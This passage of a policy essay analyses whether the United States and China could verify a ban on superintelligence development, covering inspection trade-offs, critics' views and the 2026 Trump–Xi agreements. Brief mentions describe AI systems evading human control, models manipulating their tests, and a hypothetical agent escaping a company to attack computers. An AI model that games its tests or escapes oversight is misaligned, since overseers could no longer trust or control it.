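Finke's own plan is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. These would cover loss of control, misuse and social disruption. If the members had not accepted any conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Companies that expected it to end would have a strong incentive to prepare. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would be about 100 times as large after five years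 and ready to use as soon as the limit ended.

MIRI's draft has no end date, and the whole executive council must agree to any change in its basic terms. If the United States and China disagreed about whether superintelligence had become safe, either could keep MIRI's ban in force indefinitely, while under Finke's plan either could let the ban expire.

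## Would the United States and China accept the inspections?

The United States and China might both prefer a ban to a race but still refuse the inspections a ban needs. They might refuse because an inspector who can find a secret training run can usually find other secrets too, and each country would be letting its main rival into the buildings that hold its most valuable technology.

### Inspections that reveal too much

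Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain by using what it learned to attack or out-arm the other. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). If the weakest inspections that would deter cheating are still more intrusive than a country can safely allow, there will be no agreement. According to them, this problem has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off.

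Their model shows what determines how intrusive inspections must be. Suppose a country considers building a forbidden weapon. Let λ be its chance of succeeding within a given period, *k* the cost of trying, and *G* how much better off it would be if it succeeded than if it were caught. Let *S* be the value that the agreement creates, which would disappear if the agreement collapsed. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, inspections can deter the country if

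(λ + *τ*(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where *τ* is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Take *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 1. If the chance of success is 10% per period, inspectors have to notice at least 39% of attempts. If it is 20%, they have to notice 94%. This is another reason why a ban would need more intrusive inspections as chips and algorithms improved. The formula is also lenient for AI, because it assumes that everyone finds out as soon as an attempt succeeds. A government that secretly built a superintelligence might not announce it.

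The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except violations, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspections, each would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is less true of a ban under which countries switch off or destroy their chips, since they would need time to start again.

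Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's examples. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. What they learned there could have helped the United States organise his overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses to open a data centre might likewise be hiding something other than a forbidden training run.

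Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how weak its defences were. The great powers did limit battleships, which were so large and slow to build that spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Coe and Vaynman chose three arms races to study, so their work cannot show how often the trade-off is decisive, but those three account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

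### What a data centre would reveal

The most valuable thing in many AI data centres is the model, and a spy on an inspection team might be able to steal it. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Soviet inspectors who measured American missiles had no comparable way to take one home. Stolen weights would be especially useful under a ban, because they would give a country a model it was no longer allowed to train.

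Inspections could also expose commercial secrets. Code, training data and records of failed experiments could save a competitor months of research, and inspectors could remember some of what they saw. The machines might also hold customers' files. The United States has more to lose from such leaks as long as its companies are ahead.

China also has secrets to protect. A full count of its chips would reveal how many Huawei can make, and serial numbers could show which smugglers had supplied the Nvidia chips. The United States could use both facts to tighten its export controls, so Chinese officials may fear an accurate chip register as much as American companies fear the theft of their models.

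Inspections of military work would be the hardest to accept, because an inspector might learn what a military uses AI for, how much it depends on a particular site, and where to aim a missile or cyberattack. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell computing services to the Pentagon, although classified work usually runs in separate facilities.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves. Countries almost never agreed to limit those that were both widely used and hard to tell apart from civilian technology, such as cyber weapons and military space systems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and expect AI to fall into it.

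Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's army or economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also thought inspections would show that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. A country under an AI ban might want inspectors for the same reason, particularly if its rivals were threatening to sabotage any project they suspected.

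Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is about military AI, and they assume that inspectors would have to examine how a system works. Inspectors enforcing a limit on compute would need to know much less. The forecast is more worrying for bans that depend on what a model can do, because testing a model requires access to it.

### Ways to reveal less

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s. American negotiators first proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then decided that their own side could not accept them. The two countries instead agreed to limit access and to use a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

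Several methods for checking AI chips follow the same principle, including devices that store only hashes, slow connections between groups of chips, and reruns on computers that both sides have examined. Only the slow connections are nearly ready.

A neutral agency could also carry out the inspections and report only whether each country was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, which would presumably make Chinese officials wary of such an agency.

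A cruder option, as in the battleship treaties, is to limit something that each country can monitor for itself. Satellites can usually spot the construction of a data centre with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, so the two countries could agree to ban new ones without admitting inspectors. This would also restrict permitted computing and do nothing about existing chips, but neither side would have to reveal much that the other could not already see.

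### Koonin's case against trying to prevent AI development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, thinks that better inspection methods would not make a ban work. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that they cannot control the worldwide development of more capable systems because of national self-interest, the benefits of AI and the difficulty of verification.

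Koonin thinks AI development can't be checked in the ways that nuclear and biological weapons can. Nuclear weapons require large plants and special materials that inspectors can find and count. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. AI chips, by contrast, have ordinary commercial uses, researchers have published the main methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He writes that, from outside, training a model with 70 billion weights on rented chips looks the same as forecasting the weather.

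Koonin thinks self-interest would be an obstacle even to a verifiable agreement. Governments have repeatedly promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions, then missed or revised their targets when the costs became clear. AI would be harder to give up because it also brings military power. He expects that democracies would comply visibly while closed, authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply, so a treaty would restrain the countries that worry him least.

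The benefits of AI would also make restraint hard to sustain at home. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses little that its citizens use, but one that stops developing AI may lose better cancer diagnosis, new drugs, higher crop yields and faster economic growth. Doctors, farmers and programmers would have reasons to oppose the ban. Koonin acknowledges public hostility to AI in the United States, but says critics mostly object to how companies and officials use it and to its energy needs, and that few want America to give up its lead.

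He concludes that policy should shape AI development instead of trying to prevent it. He says the US government should require leading companies to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents, and share these records confidentially with officials. It should pay for research into how models work, protect important infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and help American companies stay ahead. Abroad, it should seek narrow agreements on uses with severe dangers and few benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons.

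Koonin's argument about verification is too sweeping. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly five months on 1,000 H100s. The company renting out the chips would have records of that. Gargiulo and Kulp's probes could usually distinguish training from other work, at least on a single chip in a laboratory. Koonin also pays little attention to the handful of companies that make advanced chips, although they are the sort of physical bottleneck he says AI lacks. His argument is much stronger for small projects and for models that already exist.

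The narrow agreements Koonin favors might also be harder to verify than the limits he rejects. To enforce a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, inspectors would need to know what people ask a model to do. That information is more private than the size of a training run and just as invisible from outside. Koonin's example of a modest, targeted agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has one of the most demanding inspection systems of any arms treaty.

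The argument from self-interest is more convincing, and recent diplomacy supports it. But it depends on governments seeing superintelligence mainly as a source of power rather than as something they might lose control of. The argument from benefits is weaker against a ban that lets people keep using existing AI, though they would miss out on improvements that might save lives. Koonin notes that in another Hoover paper, the historian Niall Ferguson considers the race dangerous enough to justify a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

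### An agreement without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also assumes that the two countries will not trust each other. Unlike Koonin, Wagman thinks they could still make an agreement (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). They could keep disagreeing about censorship, surveillance and military AI as long as they agreed on which disasters neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, evade human control or help someone start an epidemic.

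Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Because perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying was the rational choice.

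A ban that takes effect only when a warning sign appears should be easier for the governments to sign than an immediate one, because it requires little of them until then. But they would then have to stop just when AI was becoming most useful to them. Most of the signs would also be visible only inside companies, so secrecy would again be a problem. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how fast the company was improving its models. Without similar access in China, the American government would have little idea whether a warning sign had appeared there.

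The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman once chaired, offers a modest precedent. The United States and China both belong to it, and its members assess each other's controls on money laundering and publicly name countries that fall short. Its assessors examine laws and how well officials apply them, but they do not search for secret government projects.

Governments might accept more intrusive inspections if they became more frightened. In the example from Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors had to notice 94% of attempts when a violator had a 20% chance of success per period. If both governments valued the agreement twice as much, raising *S* from 20 to 40, inspectors would need to notice only 34%. The governments would probably also accept more exposure of their secrets. Soviet leaders accepted missile inspections in the 1980s after deciding that their generals had exaggerated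 the danger to military secrets.

Fear helps a ban only if governments fear losing control of AI. A government that mainly feared its rival's superintelligence would also see a larger gain from building one first. With *S* at 40 and *G* raised from 100 to 200, the inspectors in the example would again have to notice more than 90% of attempts. An accident that harmed both countries might therefore help a ban more than a demonstration of how powerful AI had become.

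### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but announced no inspections and no limits on development.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | How either side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Agreed in September; both governments confirmed it | Attendance |
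| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September; both governments confirmed it | No method announced |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed in November, according to the US Treasury secretary | No method announced |
| Sharing methods for testing models | The US expects to discuss it | No method announced |
| Slowing or limiting AI development | Not agreed | No method announced |

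In Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first on AI under the Trump administration. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

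China then rejected the September calls for pacing. Some of the most prominent came from American executives, whose companies would have kept their lead if everyone had slowed equally. Amodei has made an American pause conditional on China. When he announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins".

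At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for all AI, but the Chinese State Council's English statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, despite its American name. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

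The incident channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use in a crisis, and it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The channel can't verify compliance, because a government that wanted to hide a forbidden project could simply not report it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way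 to stop disputes from escalating.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

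Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November vary. BigGo Finance, a second-hand source, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not describe any rules. The official Chinese account, in People's Daily Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting lasted an hour and that disagreements over AI chips remained.

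Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden about nuclear weapons in 2024. Such an agreement fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate what countries do with AI when nobody can verify limits on what they possess. They acknowledge that other countries can then respond to a violation only after it has done its damage. That delay may be tolerable for some military uses of AI, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

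On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as saying that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Xi sounded more cooperative but did not offer to admit inspectors either. The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

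### Starting with smaller steps

An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty describes steps for governments that are not ready for the whole agreement. They would start with confidence-building and transparency, then add stronger checks and restrictions until they reached the full limits. The dialogue and incident channel could be among the first steps, although neither the United States nor China has committed to the rest.

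Next, both countries could preserve chip sales records and declare their largest data centres. Inspectors could then count chips at a few civilian sites, test monitoring equipment there, and extend the checks as the equipment improved. Each side would see how the other handled confidential information before sharing anything more valuable. Governments could delay the most intrusive inspections until engineers had built devices that both sides trusted.

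Success in the early stages could make governments too confident. A country that planned to break the final limits could obey every early rule, because none of them would yet forbid what it wanted to do. Its clean record would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Leaders might also present a dialogue or a set of declarations as proof that they had the problem under control, and lose interest in the harder steps.

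Meanwhile, AI development would continue. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 16-fold over a three-year preparation period. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the world's chips could do the equivalent of about 430 times as much training as at the start. A government that expected strict limits at the end would also have three years to hide chips.

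Governments could reduce these risks by taking the most urgent steps, such as a register of new chips, before starting long negotiations over access to code. An early freeze on large new data centres would slow the growth in computing power while those negotiations continued. It would also show whether the two governments were willing to give anything up.
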